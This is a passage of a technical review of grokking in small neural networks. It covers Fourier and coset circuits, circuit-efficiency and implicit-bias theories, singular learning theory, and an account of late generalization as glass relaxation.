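During circuit formation, the training loss stays flat while the excluded loss rises. The network therefore fits the training pairs equally well throughout, but relies less on memorization and more on the circuit. The sum of the squared weights falls slowly in this stage and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both stages.

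Test accuracy lags behind the circuit's growth because the scores also contain the remains of memorization, which act as noise on unseen pairs. Suppose the circuit scores the correct answer r higher than each of the other 112, and memorization adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. Test accuracy is then about 1% at r = 0, 8% at r = 1, 50% at r = 2.5 and 90% at r = 4, so the circuit's early growth barely changes it. Once weight decay starts to remove the noise, the lead grows relative to it and accuracy rises quickly.

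Nanda and colleagues found direct support for this explanation. When they kept only the key frequencies, test accuracy improved during training, so the circuit could generalize before the network had removed the noise. But the stages overlap, since the restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup and the weights become much more concentrated on a few frequencies. Some of the late rise in accuracy may therefore come from a better circuit rather than less noise.

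These measures also depend on hindsight. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues suggest reducing this dependence by calculating the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest. Researchers then don't need to know in advance which frequencies the network will use, but they still need to know that it will use frequencies.

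### Weights that solve the task exactly

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that perform modular addition. His network has one hidden layer of N neurons that square their inputs. Neuron i has a frequency w and three shifts, α, β and γ. Its input weights are cos(wa + α) for the first number, a, and cos(wb + β) for the second, b. Its output weight for answer c is cos(wc + γ).

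Squaring the sum of the two inputs produces the product that addition needs:

2 cos(wa + α) cos(wb + β) = cos(w(a + b) + α + β) + cos(w(a − b) + α − β).

Multiplying the first term on the right by the output weight gives, among other terms,

½ cos(w(a + b − c) + α + β − γ).

If γ = α + β, the shifts cancel and this becomes the score from the Fourier algorithm. Every neuron then contributes ½ to the correct answer, for a total of N/2. The other terms still contain random shifts, so they partly cancel, and their sum grows only as √N. The solution is therefore approximate in a narrow network and improves as the network widens.

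Swaroop measured this improvement for p = 97. With squaring neurons, random shifts gave an average accuracy of 96% at a width of 64 and over 99.9% at 128. With ReLU neurons, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, accuracy was 37% at a width of 64 and 98% at 256.

Gradient descent finds similar weights, and Rubin and colleagues matched these to their second minimum. In trained networks, Gromov found periodic weights for which α + β − γ clustered around zero. The trained networks needed less width than the formula with random shifts, because training adjusts the shifts to cancel unwanted terms better. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to multiplication and to sums of more than two numbers.

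Gromov's experiments also show that cleanup by weight decay, as in the three-stage account, cannot explain every case of grokking, even on this task. His networks grokked under plain gradient descent without regularization, whereas the transformers of Nanda and colleagues needed weight decay or dropout. In his main example, the weights started to grow when grokking began, while in the transformer they shrank. He also reports that periodic structure was absent when the network first fitted its training data and formed during the late improvement in test accuracy.

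### Other groups and a disagreement about the algorithm

Modular addition forms a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Adding numbers modulo p amounts to combining rotations of a circle. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, but in that group the order of the operations matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a version of the Fourier algorithm for any finite group. The network assigns a square matrix ρ(a) to each element a, such that

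ρ(a) ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation. The score for answer c is the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of ρ(ab) ρ(c)⁻¹. It is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For rotations, the matrices are 2 × 2 and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), twice the score from the Fourier algorithm.

Chughtai and colleagues tested this on rearrangements of five objects, using a network with 128 hidden neurons. The network relied on two representations: the "sign" representation, which records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the "standard" representation, which assigns each rearrangement a 4 × 4 matrix. The traces of these representations explained about 85% of the variance in the scores, and using only these traces lowered the test loss by 70%. The restricted and excluded losses again showed memorization,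 circuit formation and cleanup. Across 50 seeds, networks learned different representations and different numbers of them, so Chughtai and colleagues conclude that networks share a general algorithm but vary in how they implement it.

The evidence is weaker for the step that multiplies the matrices. In the neurons assigned to the standard representation, only 11% of the variance matched ρ(ab), while 77% depended on a alone or b alone. Removing the ρ(ab) part ruined the network's performance, so the network relies on it, but this does not prove that the neurons compute it by multiplying matrices.

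Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but concluded that neurons detect simple facts about where objects go. For example, if the second rearrangement, which is applied first, moves object 5 to place 3, and the first then moves whatever is in place 3 to place 1, the combination moves object 5 to place 1.

A neuron can detect this by comparing the place where object 5 lands with the place whose contents will move to place 1. Each place is assigned a number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. One input supplies the number for the first of these places, and the other supplies the negative of the number for the second, so the inputs cancel if the places match. A ReLU neuron also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so a second neuron with reversed signs is needed to distinguish a match from a negative sum. There are 25 combinations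 of object and final place, and together they identify every rearrangement. The set of rearrangements that move a given object to a given place is a coset, which gives the circuit its name.

Finding the standard representation in the weights cannot decide between the two accounts, because any quantity that depends only on where one object goes is a combination of the entries of the standard matrices, plus a constant. Neurons that detect cosets defined by where one object goes would therefore also look like "standard" neurons. Almost every neuron studied by Stander and colleagues received only a few distinct input values, one for each coset. This is better evidence, because the coset circuit predicts it and matrix multiplication does not require it.

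The disagreement has little bearing on addition modulo a prime, because cosets come from subgroups and this group has no smaller subgroup except the trivial one. But the disagreement does show that a description can pass several ablation tests and still leave doubt about how the network performs an intermediate step.

### Structure hidden during memorization

Recent work has looked for the circuit earlier in training. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of the pairs for p = 97, with 15 seeds. Their input weights followed square waves, which switch between a high and a low value, instead of smooth cosines. The frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all 48 possibilities, whereas the transformer used only a handful. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports a similar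 spread in a network of 512 neurons, where each neuron has one frequency and together they cover all 11 available. The relation γ = α + β held almost exactly for the neurons with clear waves.

Swaroop then examined the networks at the moment they reached 99% training accuracy, when their test accuracy was still about zero. He extracted each neuron's dominant frequency and three shifts, and built a new network from ideal waves with these values. The rebuilt networks answered 85% of the test pairs correctly. In another experiment, he gave 30% of the training examples wrong labels. The fully trained networks scored only 0.4% on the test pairs, but their rebuilt versions scored 96%. Networks rebuilt from random weights in the same way scored about 1%, so the information must come from training.

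Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that the network already contains. The experiment does show that the weights contain most of the necessary information by the end of memorization, although the network cannot yet use it to answer new questions. However, the rebuilding makes many of the changes that training has yet to make. It discards all but one frequency per neuron, makes all the waves equally strong and removes the biases. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and biases, the networks rebuilt from the end of memorization did much worse.

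This also helps explain the conflict with Gromov, who saw no periodic structure at the end of memorization. A faint wave can have a measurable frequency and phase long before it is visible in the weights. Training differences may also matter, since Swaroop used strong weight decay and a different optimizer.

In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) measures how many neurons share the same dominant frequency. The first version claimed that this synchronization causes and predicts grokking in modular addition. The current version withdraws both claims and studies modular multiplication and six other groups.

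Multiplication becomes addition if one lists the numbers in a suitable order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their exponents, 2 and 3, and the answer is 3⁵, which is 5. In all 60 networks trained on multiplication, synchronization crossed a fixed threshold earlier when Sivasankar listed the answers in this order than in numerical or random order. A measure can therefore miss existing structure if it tests for the wrong kind of wave.

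Synchronization usually came before grokking for two of the three moduli, but this is weak evidence that synchronization detects the cause. Memorization also came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and by a larger average margin. The time of synchronization was also only weakly correlated with the time of grokking, with a rank correlation of 0.18. Any other progress measure supported only by the fact that it changes early has the same weakness. The restricted and excluded losses have better support because ablation links them to the computation that produces the answers.

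### The length of the delay and the effect of size

The circuit account explains in detail what networks learn on this task and, for the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied, in what order. It explains less about why they learn it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training won't necessarily find waves just because they can solve the task, and tries to derive their emergence from the training data and the resulting gradients.

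The account also does not predict how long the delay will last. All five of the main transformers finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later stages took different amounts of time. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no criterion for predicting when the change will happen. Predicting it would require knowing how fast the circuit grows and how fast memorization fades, and these rates depend on why training favors the generalizing solution. Most explanations attribute this to the solution's smaller weights.

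It is also an open question whether the change becomes singular in a large system. The noise example above suggests that cleanup alone would produce a crossover. With a million possible answers instead of 113, the lead needed for 50% accuracy rises from about 2.5 to 4.9, but accuracy still climbs over a similar range of r. A singularity would have to come from the growth of the circuit or the removal of the noise, rather than from how accuracy depends on them.

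A circuit can grow abruptly. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers, with new examples at every step. Its loss dropped suddenly as it learned individual digits, but training and test loss fell together. When they limited the training set to 700 examples, the network grokked. Sudden learning can therefore happen without a delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, and a theory that explains one may not explain the other.

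Their experiments with other moduli give only limited evidence about how grokking depends on system size. For p = 113, networks did not generalize within 40,000 epochs when trained on 20% of the pairs, grokked at 30–50%, and generalized without delay at 60% or more. For p = 401, they failed at 10% and generalized without delay at 20%. The range of training fractions that produces a delay seems to move down and narrow as p grows, as it might near a phase transition. But for p = 401 there were only three runs at each of these fractions and none between them. A larger modulus also supplies more training pairs at the same fraction, so it changes the balance between memorizing and generalizing as well as the size of the system.

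## Competition between a memorizing and a generalizing solution

In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the Fourier circuit gradually took over from memorization. Several groups explain this shift as a competition between two solutions that both fit the training data. The network learns the memorizing solution quickly, and further training slowly moves it to the generalizing one. The explanations differ on what favours the generalizing solution and on whether a barrier separates the two, as in a first-order transition.

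### Two subnetworks in one network

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, separated the two solutions by removing neurons. Each input is a list of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of the values at three positions, which the network must learn. The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and trains on 1,000 examples with weight decay.

The active subnetwork at each point in training was found by removing the neurons with the smallest input weights first and keeping the fewest that still gave the same predictions as the whole network. It was large while the network fitted only its training data, and it shrank by orders of magnitude as test accuracy rose. Of five runs, three ended with 6 neurons in the active subnetwork and two with 8.

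They then followed the final neurons back through training. Until shortly before grokking, these neurons had about the same average weight as the others. Their weights then grew rapidly while those of the other neurons decayed, and they began to reproduce the full network's test predictions on their own. A random set of equally many neurons served as a control. The method selects neurons with large final weights, which guarantees that they grow at some point, so the useful evidence is that they grew when test accuracy rose.

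The number of neurons is a clue to what they compute. Three values of ±1 have eight combinations, so eight neurons can detect one combination each. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six neurons. A four-neuron solution exists, but training did not produce it. Merrill and colleagues consider the match in numbers only suggestive, because it does not show which computation the neurons carry out.

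The dense subnetwork may do more than memorize. In a transformer trained on modular addition, Merrill and colleagues found that test accuracy was above chance before grokking. It matched the share of test pairs (a, b) for which the training set contained (b, a), so the network had probably learned that the order of the numbers doesn't matter. On division, where order does matter, accuracy stayed near zero until the network grokked.

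### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose a reason for the shift. Once a network answers every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by giving the correct answers higher scores. This usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Training should therefore favour the more efficient circuit, the one that produces a given score with smaller weights. Grokking occurs if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

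Efficiency depends on the number of training examples, D. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, so its weights grow with D. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer for new examples and needs no change. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient.

A simple calculation shows what happens near this size. Suppose that multiplying all the weights of a circuit by c multiplies its scores by c^κ. For one hidden layer of ReLU neurons without biases, κ = 2. If a circuit needs weights with a squared norm (sum of squares) of P² to produce a score of 1, it needs P² s^(2/κ) to produce a score of s. Both circuits support the correct answer on training examples, so the training loss depends only on the total score, s_M + s_G. Assuming that their squared norms add, weight decay penalizes

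P_M² s_M^(2/κ) + P_G² s_G^(2/κ),

where M stands for the memorizing circuit and G for the generalizing one. For κ < 2, the cheapest way to reach a given total is a mixture with

s_G / s_M = (P_M² / P_G²)^(κ/(2 − κ)).

For κ ≥ 2, it is cheapest to use only the more efficient circuit.

For example, if the memorizing circuit needs a squared norm of 0.02 per training example and the generalizing circuit needs 30 in total, the two squared norms are equal at D = 1,500 training examples. Above that, the generalizing circuit needs the smaller norm.

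| D | P_M² | P_G² | Generalizer's share of the score, κ = 1 | κ = 1.5 | κ = 1.8 | κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 15 | 30 | 33% | 11% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1,200 | 24 | 30 | 44% | 34% | 12% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 50% | 50% | any |
| 1,800 | 36 | 30 | 55% | 63% | 84% | 100% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 30 | 67% | 89% | 99.8% | 100% |

The strength of weight decay multiplies both penalties equally, so it does not affect the crossing point. On unseen examples, the memorizing circuit supports a wrong answer. If this support is as strong as its support for the right answers in training, the network's answer changes from wrong to right when s_G exceeds s_M. Test accuracy then jumps at D = 1,500 for every κ, even if the mixture changes gradually.

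The value of κ also determines whether a barrier separates the two solutions. For κ < 2, the penalty has a single minimum for a given total score, and this minimum moves smoothly as D changes. For κ > 2, each pure solution is a separate minimum. At κ = 3 and equal costs, an even mixture has a penalty 26% higher than either pure solution, so there is a barrier between the two minima when increasing D changes which one is lower, as in a first-order transition. At κ = 2, the preferred solution switches abruptly without a barrier. Ziyin and Ueda's linear networks and the modular model of Rubin and colleagues depend similarly on how fast the reward grows with the weights compared with the penalty.

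### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues tested their theory on one-layer transformers trained on modular addition with p = 113. To measure the efficiency of memorization, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized. For the generalizing circuit, they trained networks on many examples and checked that more than 95% of the scores' magnitude came from the waves of the Fourier algorithm. As the training set grew, memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same score, but generalizing networks did not, as the theory predicted. The efficiency of both kinds varied considerably between seeds, so each run may have its own critical training-set size.

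The theory also predicts that grokking is reversible. If a network that generalizes continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorization becomes the more efficient solution and the network should return to it. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole addition table and then on small subsets of it. Final test accuracy fell sharply from high to near zero as the subset shrank, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They found similar results on other tasks.

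This is strong evidence for a threshold that depends on the amount of data, because forgetting in general would not explain why the threshold is the same for every strength of weight decay. However, the networks had already seen every "test" pair in the first stage, so some of the lost accuracy could come from forgetting those pairs. A network that had fully generalized would not need to remember them, though.

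Near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and reach only intermediate test accuracy, which is called semi-grokking. The theory allows this but does not require it, as the table shows. Varma and colleagues trained networks with ten random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Other runs stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. The team suspects that many of the semi-grokked networks would have done the same with more training, so these runs are weak evidence for a stable mixture.

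These results do show that an apparent threshold can depend strongly on training time. Some of the networks generalized completely after training on only 12–16% of the pairs. Nanda and colleagues' networks failed to generalize with 20%, but they trained for only 40,000 epochs.

The theory's main weakness is its reliance on weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking also occurs without it and suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits. The theory also has difficulty with networks that generalize with large weights, which feature in the glass account. Finally, it assumes that the network has no circuits between the memorizing and generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues' own explanation for runs with several plateaus weakens this assumption, because they propose that the network finds a series of increasingly efficient generalizing circuits.

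### An early bias and a late bias

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network can change from one solution to another without any barrier. The theorem covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ, as in the efficiency calculation. Training starts from weights of large size α, arranged so that the initial output is zero, and uses a small weight decay γ.

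While the weights are large, a tiny change in their direction has a large effect on the output. The network can therefore fit the training data without noticeably changing the features that its neurons compute. It behaves like a linear model with fixed random features, a situation known as the kernel regime. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights roughly as α e^(−γt). Once their size is no longer large, small changes of direction are not enough to fit the data, and the network must change its features. This happens at about

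t = ln α / γ.

For α = 100 and γ = 0.0001, the formula gives a delay of about 46,000, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Doubling α adds only about 6,900 to the delay, but halving γ doubles it.

For two-class classification, the theorem describes the network at two times, (1 − c) ln α/γ and (1 + c) ln α/γ, for any fixed c between 0 and 1. As α grows without limit, the network at the first time makes the same predictions as the maximum-margin classifier with fixed features, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap for a given size of its weights. By the second time, the network has moved towards a maximum-margin solution that can use any features.

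The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, smooth activation functions, an exponential loss and initial features that can separate the training examples. It also requires γ to shrink as a power of α. ReLU networks don't meet the smoothness assumption because ReLU has a kink at zero.

Lyu and colleagues describe the transition as very sharp, but the theorem measures sharpness relative to the total delay. Weight decay takes about 4.6/γ to shrink the weights from 10 to 0.1, however large α is. That is as long as the whole delay at α = 100, and still a third of it at α = 1,000,000. As α grows, the transition could therefore take just as long in absolute terms while looking steeper on a plot of the whole run.

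The theorem also doesn't determine which of the two solutions generalizes. Lyu and colleagues constructed one classification task that depends on only three inputs, where the late solution generalizes and the network groks. In another, the early solution generalizes, and test accuracy falls suddenly after a long period near 100%, which they call misgrokking. This counts against the idea that smaller weights always bring better generalization. They also note that networks of this kind can represent the same classifier with weights of any size, so the size of the weights alone cannot explain why test accuracy changes.

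They tested the theory outside its assumptions, on modular addition with p = 97, using a ReLU network of 1,024 neurons trained on 40% of the pairs. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, and test accuracy followed after about ten times as many steps. With their learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001, weight decay alone would take 5 million steps to reduce the weights by 63%, which is the same order of magnitude as the delay. As predicted, larger initial weights and weaker weight decay lengthened the delay. Without weight decay, the network still reached perfect test accuracy, but that accuracy no longer rose sharply.

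*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) studies delays of this last kind. Training is "lazy" when the weights move so little that the features stay close to their random starting values, and "rich" when the features change. In the paper, a two-layer network was trained to fit a polynomial by gradient descent without weight decay. It first fitted most of the training data with its initial features and learned better ones later, when the training loss was already low. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant makes training lazier, because smaller changes in the weights can then fit the data.

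Without weight decay, nothing moves the weights once the training loss is exactly zero. Late feature learning of this kind must therefore come from the small training error that remains, and the training loss must still be falling even if accuracy looks flat. The theory also requires initial features that suit the task poorly and a training set large enough for the network to generalize eventually but small enough to leave a gap between training and test loss. It may explain why Gromov's networks grokked without regularization.

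### The volume of a solution

Singular learning theory compares solutions by the volume of weight space around them. For small ε, the weight settings near a good solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum occupy a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

With one weight and a loss of w², the allowed range of w is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. With d independent weights and a loss equal to the sum of their squares, λ = d/2. Each weight that doesn't affect the loss reduces λ by ½. A loss of w⁴, which is flatter near zero, gives λ = ¼. The coefficient therefore measures, in units of one half, how many independent directions the training data constrain.

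In the earlier approximation for the free energy, n L + λ log n, two solutions with the same training loss differ by (λ_M − λ_G) log n, and the one with the smaller λ is more probable when n is large. This difference has the same sign for every n above one, so if the more probable solution changes at some critical n, the change must come from a difference in loss or from the constant terms, which the approximation omits. For example, if the generalizing solution's λ is smaller by 5 but its constant term is larger by 30, the two are equally probable at n = e⁶, or about 400 examples. The theory does not provide the constants in general, so the λ values alone are not enough to locate a transition.

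Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, apply this theory to modular addition and calculate λ for networks with one hidden layer of squaring neurons. They find that λ is at most pN/2, where N is the width, for a memorizing solution in which only the output weights learn. For a solution with learned features, λ is (3p − 1)/2 for each active neuron.

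These formulas do not show that the generalizing solution has the smaller coefficient. With p = 53 and N = 1,024, the coefficient is at most about 27,000 for the memorizing solution and about 81,000 for the generalizing solution if every neuron is active. The generalizing solution is therefore certain to have the larger coefficient unless at least two thirds of the neurons are inactive. In the experiments, however, the final coefficient grew in proportion to the width, and Cullen and colleagues conclude that wider networks do not simply add redundant neurons to a small solution. The memorization formula also assumes that the network fits the whole addition table, including pairs outside the training set, so this "memorizing" solution would have no test error either.

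The measurements better support the account by Cullen and colleagues. To estimate λ, they add noise to a network's weights, keep the weights close to their current values and measure the average rise in training loss. During training, this estimate rose and fell with the test loss, although it uses only training data. Higher learning rates gave shorter delays and a lower peak in the estimate. They rely on comparisons between estimates because the absolute values depend on the sampling settings.

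The falling estimate shows that the training loss becomes less sensitive to changes in the weights as the network generalizes. Either a jump between two separate basins or a gradual move along one widening valley would produce this. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory concerns which basin is more probable and does not derive how ordinary training moves between basins.

*Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same simplification in a 48-layer transformer trained on four operations modulo 97. The transformer's attention heads move information between positions in the input. To find which heads mattered, the researchers copied the activity of individual heads from one problem into another and measured how much the answer shifted. At step 1,000, when the network had memorized its training data, influential heads were scattered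 across all the layers. By step 100,000 they were concentrated in the first and last 16 layers, and skipping the heads in the middle 16 barely reduced accuracy.

Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the embeddings also concentrated on a few frequencies and formed a ring, and the estimated complexity of the weights dropped sharply. To estimate complexity, the team sorted each layer's weights into four equal groups by value and looked for patterns in small blocks of the result. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not change this measure, so weight decay cannot lower it just by scaling the weights down.

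Zhang, Shen and colleagues interpret these changes as a discontinuous leap in organization and connect them to singular learning theory. But they compared attention heads at only four checkpoints, each ten times later than the one before, which is too coarse to distinguish a leap from a gradual change. The finding about skipped layers still shows directly that the network does not need much of its depth after it has generalized.

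### Features that emerge after the fit

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) divides the learning of two-layer networks into three stages. First, the output weights fit the training data using the random features of the hidden layer. Next, each hidden neuron independently changes its features to increase their overlap with the target. Finally, the neurons interact, and neurons with similar features repel each other.

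Weight decay makes the second stage possible. Take a single feature with value f, a target y and an output weight v. Minimizing ½(y − fv)² + ½γv² leaves an error of

y − fv = γy / (f² + γ),

which is nearly proportional to γ when γ is small. This error is the only signal that reaches the hidden neurons, so they learn at a rate proportional to γ and the delay should grow as 1/γ.

*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026) repeated Tian's main experiment with p = 71, a training fraction of 0.4 and 2,048 squaring neurons. With γ = 0.0002, test accuracy passed 50% at a median of epoch 102. With γ = 0, none of the 15 networks generalized within 400 epochs. Reducing γ from 0.00005 to 0.00001 delayed grokking from epoch 312 to epoch 1,527, roughly the predicted factor of five, although the 1,527 figure comes from a single run. Raising γ from 0.0002 to 0.0005 did not speed up grokking.

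Xu also tested Tian's repulsion theorem, which relates the sign of the interaction between two neurons to the similarity that remains between their features after accounting for the other neurons. Among the 200 most similar pairs, the signs agreed with the theorem in 86.5% at epoch 50 and 98.5% at epoch 300. With ReLU neurons, agreement reached 100%.

This test provides little evidence about grokking, because the sign rule follows from the formula for inverting a matrix and holds exactly for any features, including random ones. The disagreements probably come from an approximation that Xu used to avoid a separate calculation for each pair. Agreement also passed 95% only at epoch 175, after the networks had generalized. Over the same period, the most similar neurons became more alike, so repulsion had not driven them apart. A second proposed indicator, a pattern in the weight updates, appeared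 in all 15 runs with squaring neurons but in none of the runs with ReLU neurons. In the squaring runs, it appeared about 35 epochs after test accuracy reached 99%.

Tian's second stage is more relevant to the transition. Each neuron increases an overlap that has the same form as the reward in the single-neuron action of Rubin and colleagues. But in Tian's account the overlap rises steadily from random initial weights, whereas a barrier in the action could hold a neuron near zero. Tian also estimates that preserving the generalizing features as local optima requires about p log p training examples. The required training fraction would then shrink as (log p)/p, or by a factor of 2.8 between p = 113 and p = 401. This is consistent with the few runs that Nanda and colleagues made with the larger modulus.

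### Separate minima or a slow drift

Gradient descent with small steps and no noise only moves downhill on the training loss plus the weight-decay penalty, so a memorizing network in a separate minimum of this total would never leave it. Lyu and colleagues trained networks on modular addition using the whole training set at every step, which removes the usual source of noise, and the networks still grokked. A downhill path must therefore have led from memorization to generalization, unless the steps were large enough to jump over small barriers.

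The theories of Lyu, Kumar and Tian all describe such a path. The network comes close to fitting its training data, then drifts slowly through weight settings with low training loss, driven by weight decay or by the remaining error. None of these theories needs a second minimum. The efficiency theory is compatible with either picture, depending on how the scores grow with the weights. The subnetworks that Merrill and colleagues found are also compatible with both, because one group of neurons can replace another gradually. Only the competing-basins account assumes separate regions from the start, and the evidence for it does not yet show that a barrier divides them.

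A downhill path in one run does not rule out the first-order transition that Rubin and colleagues calculate for the final state, because a network that starts with large random weights may go around a barrier that would trap one starting near zero. A more direct test, suggested by ungrokking, is to look for hysteresis by training two groups of networks on the same small dataset, one starting from random weights and the other from weights that already generalize. If a barrier separates two minima, there should be a range of dataset sizes in which the first group keeps memorizing and the second keeps generalizing, however long training continues. If there is no barrier and the networks only drift, both groups should eventually reach the same accuracy. The test is difficult in practice because the time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, so a slow network can look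 trapped.

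## Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

A network can take a very long time to generalize without being trapped behind a barrier. Glass is the standard example of such slowness in physics. Berthier, Ozawa and Scalliet (2019) point out in *Configurational entropy of glass-forming liquids* that a liquid becomes a glass at a lower temperature if the experimenter waits longer, so this change is not a genuine phase transition.

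Zhang and colleagues map grokking onto this process:

| Glass | Network |
|---|---|
| Positions of the particles | Weights |
| Energy | Training loss |
| Rapid cooling | Fast descent of the training loss |
| Glass | Network that has memorized its training data |
| Slow relaxation | Late generalization |

A liquid becomes a glass if it cools far enough and fast enough. A network with many more weights than training examples can reach a very low loss, which corresponds to a low temperature. Optimizers such as AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, lower the loss quickly and with little random disturbance, so the weights have no time to move through other configurations. Once the loss is low, the gradients are tiny and the weights change slowly.

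### Entropy as a measure of volume

To find out where a network would settle at equilibrium, Zhang and colleagues use the Boltzmann entropy

S(L, A) = ln V(L, A),

where V is the volume of weight settings that give a training loss L and a test accuracy A. Bounds on the weights of each layer keep the volume finite. If a weight can vary freely between −1 and 1, it contributes ln 2 ≈ 0.7 to the entropy. If it has to stay within 0.01 of a particular value, it contributes ln 0.02 ≈ −3.9. Freeing 10,000 weights from such a constraint would raise S by about 46,000, so entropy differences between networks can be enormous.

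This entropy counts all solutions within the bounds, unlike the local learning coefficient, which describes the volume close to one solution. At equilibrium, a network with a given loss is a random draw from all weight settings with that loss, so its most likely test accuracy is the one at which S is largest. The equilibrium curve shows this accuracy for each loss.

Earlier work suggested that this curve favours generalization. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) measured the entropy of small networks that classify points on a spiral. Among networks with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, which increased with network depth. Yang and colleagues later found that high-entropy networks usually generalize better than networks trained with ordinary optimizers, and called this the high-entropy advantage. Zhang and colleagues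 applied the idea to grokking.

### Wang–Landau molecular dynamics

Random sampling cannot measure these volumes, because it would almost never find the rare states. If three groups of states have volumes of 1, 100 and 10,000, a random sampler visits the smallest group about once in 10,000 tries. In a network, the ratios are far larger. Wang–Landau molecular dynamics solves this by driving the network away from states that it has already visited:

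1. Divide the possible values of ln L and A into a grid, and set the estimated entropy S to zero in every cell.
2. Treat each weight cᵢ as the position of a particle with mass 1, and give it the acceleration −∂S/∂cᵢ, together with friction and random kicks at a temperature of 1.
3. After each step, add a small amount to S in and around the network's current cell.
4. Repeat, increasing this amount steadily at first and later reducing it in proportion to 1/t.

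Each addition raises the estimate for the network's current cell, which pushes the network towards cells with a lower estimate. With a fixed estimate, the motion would visit each weight setting with a probability proportional to e^(−S), and therefore each cell with a probability proportional to V e^(−S). When S equals ln V, up to a constant, this product is the same for every cell, so the network visits all cells equally often and the estimate stops changing shape. In the example with three groups, this happens when the estimates are 0, 4.6 and 9.2. The method gives only differences in entropy, because adding the same constant to every cell's estimate doesn't change the motion.

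Test accuracy changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smooth version by applying an S-shaped function to the difference between the correct answer's score and the highest score among the wrong answers. They also add a temporary bias that pushes the network away from high training losses, where most of the volume of parameter space lies.

### No barrier between memorization and generalization

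They applied the method to a transformer with one layer and a model dimension of 128, trained on half of the 4,489 pairs for p = 67. They chose three tasks of increasing difficulty:

| Task, modulo 67 | Ordinary training with AdamW | Sampling updates | Equilibrium state at low training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | groks | 60 million | generalizes |
| x² + y | groks, with a longer delay | 80 million | generalizes |
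| x³ + xy² + y | never generalizes | 20 million | does not generalize |

They stopped when the maps no longer changed substantially, after about 16,000 hours of GPU time in total. On the third task, which Power and colleagues' network failed to learn modulo 97, the sampler found some networks with a test accuracy of about 20%, compared with 1.5% for guessing. These networks were not the most common kind, so high entropy does not guarantee generalization.

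For the first two tasks, ordinary training with AdamW followed an L-shaped path through the map. Training loss fell first while test accuracy stayed low, and test accuracy rose later, at low loss. Along this second part of the path, no dip in entropy separated memorization from generalization. The equilibrium curve was continuous at low loss. It was far from the AdamW path, because memorizing networks had much lower test accuracy than the equilibrium state at the same training loss. This gap was particularly large for x² + y.

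Zhang and colleagues conclude that a memorizing network is far from equilibrium and slowly relaxes towards it. The map showed a single connected region of high entropy whether it used smoothed accuracy or test loss.

They then removed grokking by rescaling the weights after every step to keep their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, at 30. In networks with model dimensions of 32, 64 and 128, the AdamW path ran just below the equilibrium curve. They take this to confirm that networks without grokking do not behave like a glass. However, fixing the norm changed both the training path and the set of networks counted in the entropy. The sampler could no longer reach states of severe memorization, so the gap may have narrowed partly because those states were missing from the map.

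### The weight norm as an explanation

The idea of fixing the norm comes from *Omnigrok*, in which Liu and colleagues explain grokking by the size of the weights. They trained the network with the norm fixed at a series of values and plotted the resulting losses. The training loss was L-shaped, high for small norms and close to zero above some value. The test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate norm w_c. They call the region around this minimum the Goldilocks zone.

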